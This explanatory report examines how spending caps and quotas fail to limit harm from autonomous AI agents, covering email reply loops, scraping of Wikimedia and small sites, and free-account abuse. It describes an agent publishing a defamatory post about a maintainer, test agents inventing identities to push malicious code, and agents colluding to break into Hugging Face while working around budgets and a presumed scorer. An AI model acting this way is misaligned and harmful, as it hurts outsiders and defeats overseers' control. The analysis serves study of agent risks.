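A self-described AI agent named Kai Gritun joined GitHub on 1 February 2026 and opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks, according to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. That is about one per repository, so no single project would have noticed a flood. Maintainers accepted several of the pull requests. The account also emailed maintainers to look for paid work. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes its message to Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database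 PouchDB. In it, the account introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent", though a person could have been directing it.

### When automatic replies answer each other

Agents that reply to messages automatically can turn one email into thousands. If each message triggers *m* automatic replies on average, the *n*th round of replies contains *mⁿ* messages. When *m* is 1.5, perhaps because every message gets one reply and every second message also gets one from a third agent, the 20th round contains 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 messages, and all the rounds together contain about 10,000. When *m* is 0.8, the chain ends after an average of five messages, counting the first. When *m* is exactly 1, the chain can continue forever, as when two out-of-office replies answer each other.

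Charging for messages could curb this growth by giving agents a reason to send fewer replies, which a free channel does not. If the price made agents drop more than a third of their replies, *m* would fall from 1.5 to below 1 and the chain would die out.

A usage budget stops the loop only after many messages have been sent. If every reply costs half a cent and all the agents share one $20 budget, the money runs out in round 18, after 4,000 messages. If fifty agents have $20 each and send equal numbers of replies, the loop lasts until round 28 and produces 200,000 messages. An old-fashioned autoresponder uses no language model, so a budget for model use would not stop it.

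Something similar may be happening at curl, with people involved. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces fixes, researchers have their models look for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes, which leads to more reports. He doesn't say how many new reports each round of fixes prompts, so it is unclear whether this cycle grows or dies out.

RFC 3834, an internet standards document from 2004, describes how to prevent email reply loops without charging anyone. It defines a header called Auto-Submitted, a line that mail software can read and people normally don't see. An automatic reply carries the value "auto-replied", and other responders should not answer a message with that header unless its value is "no". If a person writes to someone on holiday, the out-of-office reply carries this header, so the sender's autoresponder does not answer it. The chain ends after one automatic reply,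 whatever *m* would otherwise have been. The document also recommends that an out-of-office responder send the same notice to the same person no more than once in seven days.

The rule relies on senders honestly marking automated mail. An agent that types into Gmail's compose window, as the AI Village agents did, produces mail that software will treat as written by a person. The email to Pike included a notice that it came from an AI system, but the notice was in the body text, which an ordinary autoresponder would not check.

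In 2025, protocols for messages between agents had no full safeguard against loops of automatic replies. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) labels each message as coming from the requesting side or the answering agent. The label doesn't show whether a person wrote the message, and the protocol doesn't count the automatic replies that led to it. A closed task can't restart, but an agent can open a new one. Operators could put a reply count in the optional metadata, but other agents wouldn't have to read it. Some toolkits for building agents, such as Microsoft's AutoGen, let a developer limit consecutive automatic replies, though the limit covers only the agents that the developer controls.

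Copying the email rule exactly would not work, because agents often need to answer other agents. A shop's agent, for example, has to answer automated enquiries to be useful. Counting the automatic replies in an exchange and refusing any above a set limit would allow useful exchanges and still stop runaway ones. The robot emojis suggest that many agents would mark themselves if asked, at least when doing so gets them faster approval. People have been less reliable. According to LWN, when curl added a box for declaring the use of AI, it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had used it.

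## Who pays when agents scrape websites or use up free accounts?

An unwanted email takes up its recipient's time, whereas a request for a web page uses computing and bandwidth that the site's owner pays for. The script in the earlier example could fetch 1.44 million pages for $20. The cost to the sites depends largely on which pages the script requests.

### Rarely read pages cost the most

Large sites can serve popular pages cheaply because they keep copies in a cache, which answers repeat requests without fetching the original again. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, has two main data centres and five caching centres (Petrillo and Müller, *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*). *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes what happens when someone opens an article.

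1. The request goes to the data centre closest to the reader. If that centre has a recent copy of the article, it sends the copy.
2. If it has none, the request travels on to a main data centre, which looks up the page and sends it back.
3. The centre near the reader keeps a copy for the next person who asks.

People tend to open the same articles, so a stored copy is often enough to serve them. Crawlers, or scrapers, also open pages that hardly anyone reads. Their requests are more likely to reach a main data centre, and the copy stored afterwards may never serve anyone else.

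Even a modest share of AI traffic can make a website's cache much less effective. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search agents, cites an experiment that sent AI requests through Varnish, a caching program. The share of requests that the cache could not answer doubled when AI traffic reached 25% of the total and tripled at 100%, so the first quarter caused half of the increase. One likely reason is that a cache has limited room, so pages stored for a crawler push out pages that people want.

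### What Wikimedia measured

Mueller and colleagues reported on 1 April 2025 that bots generated at least 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic (requests that reach the main data centres) but only about 35% of its page views. If both percentages describe the same visits, each page view by a bot produced about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as one by a person (65/35 divided by 35/65).

Bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had also grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs that collect images for AI models. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reports this as growth in overall bandwidth, but the original figure covers only multimedia.

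None of these figures is in dollars, so they don't give a harm per dollar. Some of the harm also wouldn't appear on an invoice. Wikimedia builds its network to absorb surges in traffic, but Mueller and colleagues explain that the steady growth in scraping leaves less room for them. In one surge, after former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Wikimedia's network traffic doubled, and pages loaded slowly for some users for about an hour.

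Some of the load may be due to a lack of bulk media downloads. A member of the Signpost, the Wikipedia community newspaper that republished the article, objected that Wikimedia provides its text as bulk files but had not done the same for its media collection in over a decade. Anyone who wanted all the images had to request them individually. Mueller replied that scrapers also take content that is available in bulk, and that their operators probably prefer one tool that works on every site. Bulk media files would help considerate collectors but probably wouldn't stop general-purpose scrapers.

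The 35% figure was probably too low. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that Wikimedia had counted some bots, built to evade its detection, as human visitors. Human page views between March and August 2025 were 8% lower than a year earlier, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Wikimedia depends on readers for donations and new editors, so it was losing some of its support while its load grew.

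By March 2026 Wikimedia was blocking or slowing about 25% of all automated requests, up to billions a day, because the crawlers sending them broke its rules. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) says crawler operators have turned to residential proxy companies, which sell access to people's home and mobile connections. Requests sent this way look like ordinary reading, and the networks can include hundreds of millions of addresses.

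### Two small sites

Smaller sites have fewer engineers and less spare capacity. *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* (Miller, 2025) describes a research database at the Pratt Institute that was receiving about a million requests a day by the end of September 2025. Its server, which had only two virtual processors, began to time out and needed reboots. Miller blocked IP addresses, sometimes thousands at once, but the scrapers immediately switched to new ones. He finally put Cloudflare's filtering service in front of the site, though he was reluctant to because he thinks such services make the web more centralised.

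Only 15% of the requests came from bots that identified themselves. More than half of the traffic came from addresses in Brazil, and Miller infers that a large scraping operation was based there. The operator could also have been elsewhere and rented Brazilian home connections through residential proxies.

museum-digital's *updates ai scrapers and resilience* (2025) describes similar trouble at a platform for museum collections. Its traffic rose from between 10 and 30 requests a second to between 500 and 700 in about a year. The platform rents its servers at a flat rate, so the scrapers added nothing to its bill. They did contribute to its least stable week in about four years, although a software upgrade in the same week was also to blame. The staff reorganised the servers, restricted the generation of PDFs and replaced the default image viewer with one that needs less work from the server.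 They also saw a benefit, because the scrapers acted as a free stress test that exposed inefficient pages.

Charging scrapers only for the increase in a site's bill would have paid museum-digital nothing, because the scraping took up staff time and interrupted other people's work but did not raise its bill.

### How much of the load comes from agents?

*FP-Agent* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of AI bot. Training crawlers collect text and images for building models, and search crawlers build an index. Assistant crawlers fetch a page when a user asks a question. Browsing agents carry out tasks on websites. A company that runs a training crawler wants the traffic the crawler generates, so that traffic isn't runaway behaviour.

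Totals for automated traffic do not separate these uses or show how much of the traffic comes from agents. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that the security company Imperva classed more than 53% of all requests to its customers as automated in 2025. Cloudflare's figure for June 2026 was 57.5%, but it covers only requests for web pages.

Cloudflare also sorts crawlers by purpose. In June 2026, training accounted for 52% of the crawler requests that it could classify. Crawlers with several purposes, such as Google's, made more than 36% of them, which left less than 12% for everything else. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) cites Cloudflare data from 2025 in which training crawlers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users.

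Agents therefore seem to account for a small share of the traffic whose purpose is known. But most of the traffic at Miller's site was unidentified, and Wikimedia's 65% covers bots of every kind, so these figures don't measure how much of either load came from agents.

The agents' share could also grow quickly. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. However, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* found that AI search services reuse a fetched page across accounts, so one request to the site can serve several users.

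### The Wikidata outage

The clearest case of heavy traffic from agents involves Wikidata, Wikimedia's free database of facts. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents it believes OpenAI operated had made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and Wikimedia's media library. It said the agents had also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone run complex searches of the database. Wikimedia thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

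The outage lasted almost four days. At its worst, half of all outside requests timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). According to the engineers' log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the overloaded database began rejecting requests, including those from Wikimedia's own program for adding new facts. The query service fell behind, which triggered a safeguard that slowed requests to the main Wikidata site as well.

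The engineers first limited the heaviest users they could find in a sample of one in every 128 requests across all Wikimedia sites. The sample missed one scraper, which they found on the fifth day in the service's full logs. Once they blocked it, the rate of timeouts returned to normal. Novaknown reports that the earlier limits had restricted some legitimate users.

The log lists scrapers as the cause of the outage and contains no reference to OpenAI. OpenAI is reviewing the findings with Wikimedia but has not independently verified that its agents contributed, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. Even 900,000 queries, if all were sent during the outage, would average fewer than three a second. That could do serious damage only if many of the queries were demanding or if they came in bursts. The service was already fragile before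 May because it relied on database software whose developers had abandoned it in 2018.

### Who ends up paying for scraping

Sites used to tolerate crawlers because search engines sent visitors in return. In mid-2025 Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). The ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI and 73,000 to one for Anthropic. *terms.txt* reports that Anthropic's ratio had fallen below 2,000 by July 2026, but part of the drop may come from how the traffic was labeled, because Anthropic was dividing it among crawlers with separate purposes at the time. A crawler that only collects training data sends no visitors.

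Wikimedia now asks heavy users to pay. According to Daily Dot's *It’s really not fair*, co-founder Jimmy Wales said that Wikimedia's "donors aren't donating to subsidize Sam Altman", OpenAI's chief executive. Google was already a customer of Wikimedia Enterprise, the paid service for bulk access. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) describes newer deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. OpenAI is not among the partners, according to *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026).

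These deals shift part of the cost back onto companies that agree to pay. They do little about an agent that uses Wikidata during another task, unless its operator has a contract and has set the agent up to use the paid service. Even a company willing to pay may not know what it downloads. Petrillo and Müller found that several teams at one large company may download the same data, and that big companies don't always have a full view of their own traffic.

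Khattar and Kostakis support charging AI companies, but worry that Wikimedia could come to depend on a few of them. They propose a levy on heavy commercial use, with a cap on the share of Wikimedia's budget that any one company or sector may provide.

A court could also make an operator pay. Pattison and colleagues recount a case from 2000 in which eBay stopped a company whose crawler generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, on the ground that it trespassed on eBay's property. Intel lost a similar claim in 2003 against a man who had sent mass emails to tens of thousands of its employees, because the emails did not damage or impair its servers. US trespass law can therefore protect a server's capacity, but it gives little help when the loss is people's time. A site must also find out who sent the traffic, which took Wikimedia months with OpenAI's agents.

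### Free accounts

An agent can also use up computing that a provider gives away to attract customers. If a service gives $5 of credit to every new account, an agent that opens forty accounts gets $200 of computing, none of which counts toward its spending cap. The provider probably loses less than $200, because its prices include a profit and some of its machines would otherwise have been idle.

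Free credit for language models can also weaken a usage budget. If an operator gives an agent $20 for model requests and the agent collects another $200 of credit from free accounts elsewhere, it has eleven times the intended amount. A script it leaves running could keep using the free credit after the original budget has run out.

People have used up free accounts on a large scale with ordinary scripts. In January 2023 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a group that had created more than 130,000 accounts on cloud services, mainly to mine cryptocurrency. At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. Some of its scripts used simple image analysis to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. The security company Sysdig estimated in October 2022 that providers would lose more than $100,000 for each Monero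 coin the group mined. A coin was then worth roughly $150, so the estimated loss to providers was several hundred times the group's revenue.

That group did not need AI agents. An agent with a browser could fill in the same forms, and it might do so without criminal intent, because a free account lets it finish a task after its credit has run out. OpenAI's agents seem to have looked for free resources in a similar way. The Wikimedia Foundation believes they kept notes on their tasks in its public note-taking tool and tried, without success, to fetch data from other websites through it.

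Providers usually respond to free-account abuse by making each account harder to open or less valuable. If a phone check forces an abuser to rent a number for 25 cents, a $5 free allowance yields $20 of computing for every dollar spent. Cutting the allowance to $1 reduces the yield to $4. A provider can also ask for a payment card and grant one allowance per card, which works until the abuser finds a supply of cards.

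These defences also burden honest users. A card requirement excludes people who have no card, including many students, and a phone check requires people to give up some privacy. Cutting the allowance from $5 to $1 means that an abuser needs 200 accounts instead of 40 to get $200, but an honest newcomer loses $4. In 2021, GitLab, a service for software developers, began requiring new free users to provide a card before using its shared machines, because people were using them to mine cryptocurrency. Heroku, a service for running web applications, ended its free plans for everyone in November 2022, after complaining of the effort needed to deal with fraud and abuse.

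### The case for letting agents in

Blocking agents also has drawbacks. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and handle paperwork for people who can't afford an assistant, and could make it easier to leave a dominant platform. They also argue that anyone allowed to use a site should normally be free to send an agent instead, just as they may choose their own browser.

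Pattison and colleagues accept server load as a legitimate reason for restrictions, provided a site uses the mildest restriction that works. Their proposal would not protect training crawlers from bans. Agents would have to identify themselves and show that a user had authorised them, and platforms would have to disclose which agents they block and why. Wikimedia's policy already comes close to this, since it gives bots higher limits the more strongly they identify themselves and lets anyone crawl slowly.

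The proposal would be harder for a small site to apply. Miller could easily have blocked the bots that identified themselves, but the trouble came from others that didn't. A rule that agents must identify themselves helps only if the site can recognise the agents that break it, and residential proxies make that difficult. A volunteer whose server is failing may have no milder option than blocking whole countries for a few hours.

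The disagreement is sharper over lost income. Pattison and colleagues doubt that protecting advertising revenue justifies blocking agents, since the law already lets people use ad blockers. They expect sites to earn more from licences and from small payments that agents make for access. People rarely bother to decide whether an article is worth a few cents, but an agent could decide for them. They acknowledge that advertising income might collapse before these alternatives mature, and would allow restrictions based on cost in the meantime. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but someone who gets an answer through an agent may never visit the site to see a request to donate or a button to edit.

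## How much harm can a few messages do to a person?

Spam, scraping and the abuse of free accounts do most of their damage through repetition. One extra page request costs Wikimedia almost nothing, and only huge numbers of them become a burden. A quota limits the number of actions regardless of what they cost, so it could reduce these harms even where a spending cap fails. But a quota can do little to stop an agent from hurting someone with a single blog post or a short exchange of messages.

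### An agent attacks a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. People download it about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 he received a pull request from MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Matplotlib accepts new code only if a person involved can show that they understand it, so Shambaugh closed the request. He describes what followed in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and three later posts on his blog, The Shamblog.

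The agent went through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its own blog. The agent accused him of prejudice, blamed the rejection on insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. It then posted a link to the attack in the matplotlib discussion, according to Willison (2026).

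Shambaugh's more ordinary explanation for the rejection is that the maintainers had set the task aside so new programmers could learn how to contribute. He had spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken him. The maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged the code anyway.

It is hard to say how much harm the attack did. Shambaugh spent hours the same day drafting a public reply. He estimated informally that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually when people had followed a link straight to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and had to withdraw the article. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* adds that he lost a great deal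 of privacy by coming forward.

He was also better prepared than most people would be. He knew a program had written the attack, not an obsessive stranger who might want to hurt him physically, and he had already removed his personal details from the sites that sell them. He thinks his reply has worked for now, but he worries that an employer's AI tool could one day find the attack and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

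### Did the agent act alone?

According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and apologised to Shambaugh in case the "experiment" had harmed him. The operator had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It looked for projects, fixed bugs, answered comments and blogged about its work, and it scheduled most of this itself. The operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, and claims not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication.

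A text file in plain English defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to let people intimidate it, but also not to be an asshole or leak private information. The agent could edit the file, and the operator says they don't know when the line "Don't stand down" appeared, so it is unclear whether a person or the agent wrote it.

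In the last of his four posts on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent, or prompted a chatbot for it by hand.

His main evidence is the agent's GitHub record, which shows activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. The agent also did its research and wrote two long posts faster than a person could have by hand. However, the operator is anonymous, has released no logs, and could have sent the agent a message at any time during the 59 hours. The steady activity is good evidence that a program was running, but not of who chose the target. Willison thinks an OpenClaw agent might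 well launch such an attack unprompted, but points out that a person could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control.

Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference to the victim whether the agent acted alone or on its operator's orders. That seems right, though the distinction affects which controls could help. A more careful operator could have restrained an agent that acted alone, but the operator's own limits would not have protected Shambaugh if the operator ordered the attack.

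The agent kept running for six days after the attack, submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the agent's GitHub account then went quiet. There is no sign that the agent ran out of money.

### What the attack would cost

A similar attack would be cheap today. At the Sonnet 5.5 price used earlier, writing 1,100 words would cost about 1.5 cents, and first reading 40 average web pages about the target, once each, would add 20 cents. The total of about 21 cents is only an illustration, because the operator hasn't said which models the agent used or how much it read. Two hours of Shambaugh's time, at $30 an hour, would be worth about 280 times as much, not counting any damage to his reputation.

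A usage budget could have prevented the attack only by running out in the first eight hours. If the agent spent money at a steady rate, it had used about 14% of its eventual total by then, and an operator who wanted two and a half days of coding would have set the budget much higher. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. A budget with one company would not have counted spending with the others.

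The agent mentioned cost once in its comments. It wrote that the operator had told it not to "waste tokens arguing" with maintainers, but only after the attack. Shambaugh found the comment confused and gave it little weight.

Nobody seems to know how common such attacks are. In November 2026, Matias (2026) asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment, and linked to Shambaugh's case. He expects both deliberate and unintended harassment to increase.

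### A security test that reached real people

MJ Rathbun wrote under one name and was open about being an AI agent. In July 2026, another agent pretended to be several people.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what new models could do in the hands of an attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one test asked agents to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, and AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. All 19 came from two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

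| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent seems to have wrongly believed that the project was part of the challenge, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) describes. The agent invented identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. The diagram's timeline covers about 34 hours.

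A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic from a test machine. The alert was not based on spending or the number of messages. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these runs as they happened. It has since begun to add such monitoring, along with tighter network controls.

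### How much do the test conditions explain?

AISI had made such behaviour easier by deliberately giving the agents open access to the internet and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that these conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". In some runs, a faulty task prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended task. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people either, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

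Experts disagree about how much to read into the incident. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately equip capable agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the behaviour itself more seriously, pointing out that agents from several developers have used methods that nobody authorised, including during intrusions in other companies' tests, even though preventing this is worth billions of dollars to the developers.

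Mitchell's point explains why the agents attacked something, but it explains less well why they attacked outsiders. The faulty prompts don't fully explain that either, because some agents attacked outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers put models into simulated copies of the original test. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A model's stated judgement about harm is therefore a poor safeguard, because the model can answer correctly and still attack.

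Anthropic ran its own analysis, in which models continued the original run from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The 83% applies only once Mythos 5 has reached that point, and a fresh run might never reach it. In the original test, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included at least one unsanctioned action. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other companies, although the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

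### How often do people fall for a well-written message?

AISI's agent failed because the maintainer was suspicious. Phishing experiments give some idea of how often people don't suspect a message. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person.

In the clearest experiment on real people, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (December 2024) compared four kinds of email by the share of recipients who clicked the link. Ordinary scam emails taken from online databases got 12%. Emails written by human experts and emails a language model produced without help both got 54%. When a person helped the model, the figure rose only to 56%. The automated system also looked up each participant beforehand and found accurate, useful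 information in 88% of cases. The models tested are now nearly two years old, so the results may understate what current ones can do.

Two other studies give the cost of such emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating an email from someone's public social media data at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. With *SpearBot* (2024), a system that revises its drafts in response to criticism from other models, an email to a worker cost 12.8 cents and one to a student cost 15.2 cents. The revising probably accounts for most of the difference, since both studies used prices of $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

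The table below applies the 54% click rate to all these emails, which gives only a rough guide because nobody measured that rate for them. The second row recalculates SpearBot's student emails at the Sonnet 5.5 price.

| Email | Cost per email | Emails for $20 | Clicks at 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, upper figure | 0.4 cents | 5,000 | 2,700 |
| *SpearBot*, student, Sonnet 5.5 price | 4.6 cents | 439 | 237 |
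| *SpearBot*, worker, original price | 12.8 cents | 156 | 84 |
| *SpearBot*, student, original price | 15.2 cents | 131 | 71 |

A fraudster who wants access to one company may need only one of its employees to click. If each recipient clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *n* recipients clicks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At the 12% click rate of ordinary scam emails, five emails have a 47% chance of getting at least one click. At the 54% rate of personalized scam emails, five have a 98% chance, which would take about 30 ordinary ones to match. A quota of five emails a day would therefore still offer some protection against ordinary scam emails, but very little against personalized ones. A click doesn't always lead to a loss, because the recipient may notice something wrong on the next page, or the company may require a second proof of identity.

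### The victim's bank can still stop a payment

Some frauds take many messages because the fraudster has to win the victim's trust before asking for money. These cost more to run, since the model normally rereads the conversation before each reply. Suppose an agent and its victim each send 100 messages of 100 tokens. The model then reads a million tokens and writes 10,000, which costs $2.10 at the Sonnet 5.5 price. A $20 limit covers nine such conversations. If one of the nine victims sends $10,000, the loss is 500 times the limit.

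The large payment in this fraud comes out of the victim's account, so the agent's spending cap doesn't cover it. A limit on the victim's account can help. If a bank limits transfers to new payees to $500 a day, the victim can lose at most $500 before the next day, which gives a relative or a bank employee time to ask questions. The bank may also hold a payment that looks suspicious. If the victim's own agent makes the payment, a payment mandate with a list of approved payees would block a transfer to a stranger.

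These protections are weaker than they look, because a fraudster can persuade the victim to raise the limit or tell the bank that nothing is wrong. The US limits on a consumer's liability for unauthorised charges may not apply, since the victim authorised the payment. But a payment still passes through an institution that can refuse it and can sometimes get the money back.

Damage to a reputation doesn't pass through any such institution. Readers saw the attack on Shambaugh as soon as the agent published it, and neither the agent's apology nor his reply could undo that. Similarly, someone who has typed a password into a fake page can change it later, but can't recall files that an intruder has already copied. The open-source project in AISI's test was safer because a maintainer had to approve the malicious code first. If the maintainer had approved it, it could have reached everyone who installed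 the next version.

### When a single act is enough

A quota limits harm in the same way as a spending cap, with a count in place of a sum of money. If an agent may act at most *N* times and no single act does more harm than *H*, then

total harm ≤ *N* × *H*.

For ordinary unwanted email, *H* is small. At the earlier figure of 8.3 cents of lost time per email, a quota of 50 emails a day limits the harm to about $4 a day. When one act can get someone fired or let an intruder into a company, *H* is enormous, and even a quota of one act allows all of that harm. Curl's limit of two open pull requests per contributor would not have stopped AISI's agent from submitting its malicious code, because the agent needed only one pull request.

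Caps and quotas still limit the number of victims. Shambaugh fears that one person with a hundred agents could defame thousands of people. At 21 cents per attack, a $20 spending cap would pay for 93 attacks. A quota of one blog post a day would allow about 30 a month, but it would not reduce the harm to each of those victims.

Lowering *N* to zero would prevent the harm, but it would also forbid the action altogether, and MJ Rathbun's operator wanted frequent blog posts in order to follow what the agent was doing. The alternative is to lower *H* by having someone check each act before it takes effect, as the maintainer did with the malicious code. MJ Rathbun's operator had opportunities to do that, but when the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me", according to the operator's statement on The Shamblog.

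## Do attacks on computer systems show up as spending?

An attack always uses computing, so somebody pays for it, but the bill may go to an account that the spending cap doesn't cover, or it may look like the cost of ordinary work. The UK AI Security Institute noticed its runaway test agents through unusual network traffic. Other intrusions in 2026 were larger and hit real companies.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

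In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a known software weakness, writes an attack that exploits it, and proves that the attack works by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

The agents found they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

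Most of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without attacking anything, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags.

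Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's account of the attack includes no purchases. They got in with passwords and access tokens that other people had accidentally published, including 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset.

OpenAI supplied the computing for the models, but the agents also used other people's computers and storage. They ran commands on a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Modal's chief technology officer, quoted by Willison, said the customer had left the machine open for anyone on the internet to use. The agents also stored files in a stranger's account at another company and ran code on Hugging Face's own servers.

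### Each agent had a budget

OpenAI had given the agents usage budgets of various sizes, some large enough for many days of work. METR's report leaves out the exact figures at OpenAI's request. The budgets did not contain the attack, and METR describes several ways the agents worked around them.

The agent that started the message board had little of its budget left when another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent handed over its notes so that the second could continue the research. The second then assigned work to hundreds of other agents, so the limit on each agent's spending did not limit the project as a whole.

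Some agents also became more useful to the group when their budgets ran low, because they had less to lose. Recruiters looked for these agents and pressed them to volunteer for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test. Some agents also left behind small programs to report on the scorer after the agents had finished, and a few of those programs sent reports.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process, rather than a budget limit, probably killed them, because so many stopped together and it had not seen the agents discuss a time when their budgets would run out.

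Some evidence suggests that smaller budgets would have helped. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe their surroundings and join the message board. A lower limit might have ended many runs before the agents found each other. It would also have defeated part of the test's purpose, which was to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

### Would the bill have looked unusual?

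Neither OpenAI nor METR gives a cost for the agents' model use, and the main model was never offered for sale. METR says most of the records it read were very long, often many millions of tokens. If each of the 700 attackers had used 5 million tokens at the Sonnet 5.5 input price of $2 per million, the cost would have been $10 per agent, or $7,000 in all. Rereading earlier text could have made the real cost much higher.

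OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. An agent trying to break into Hugging Face uses tokens in much the same way as one working on its assigned task, and both drew on budgets that OpenAI had approved. A few hundred attackers among that many agents might not have changed total spending enough for anyone to notice.

The investigation was expensive too. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to have models analyse roughly 1,300 records, or about $300 per record.

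### What raised the alarm

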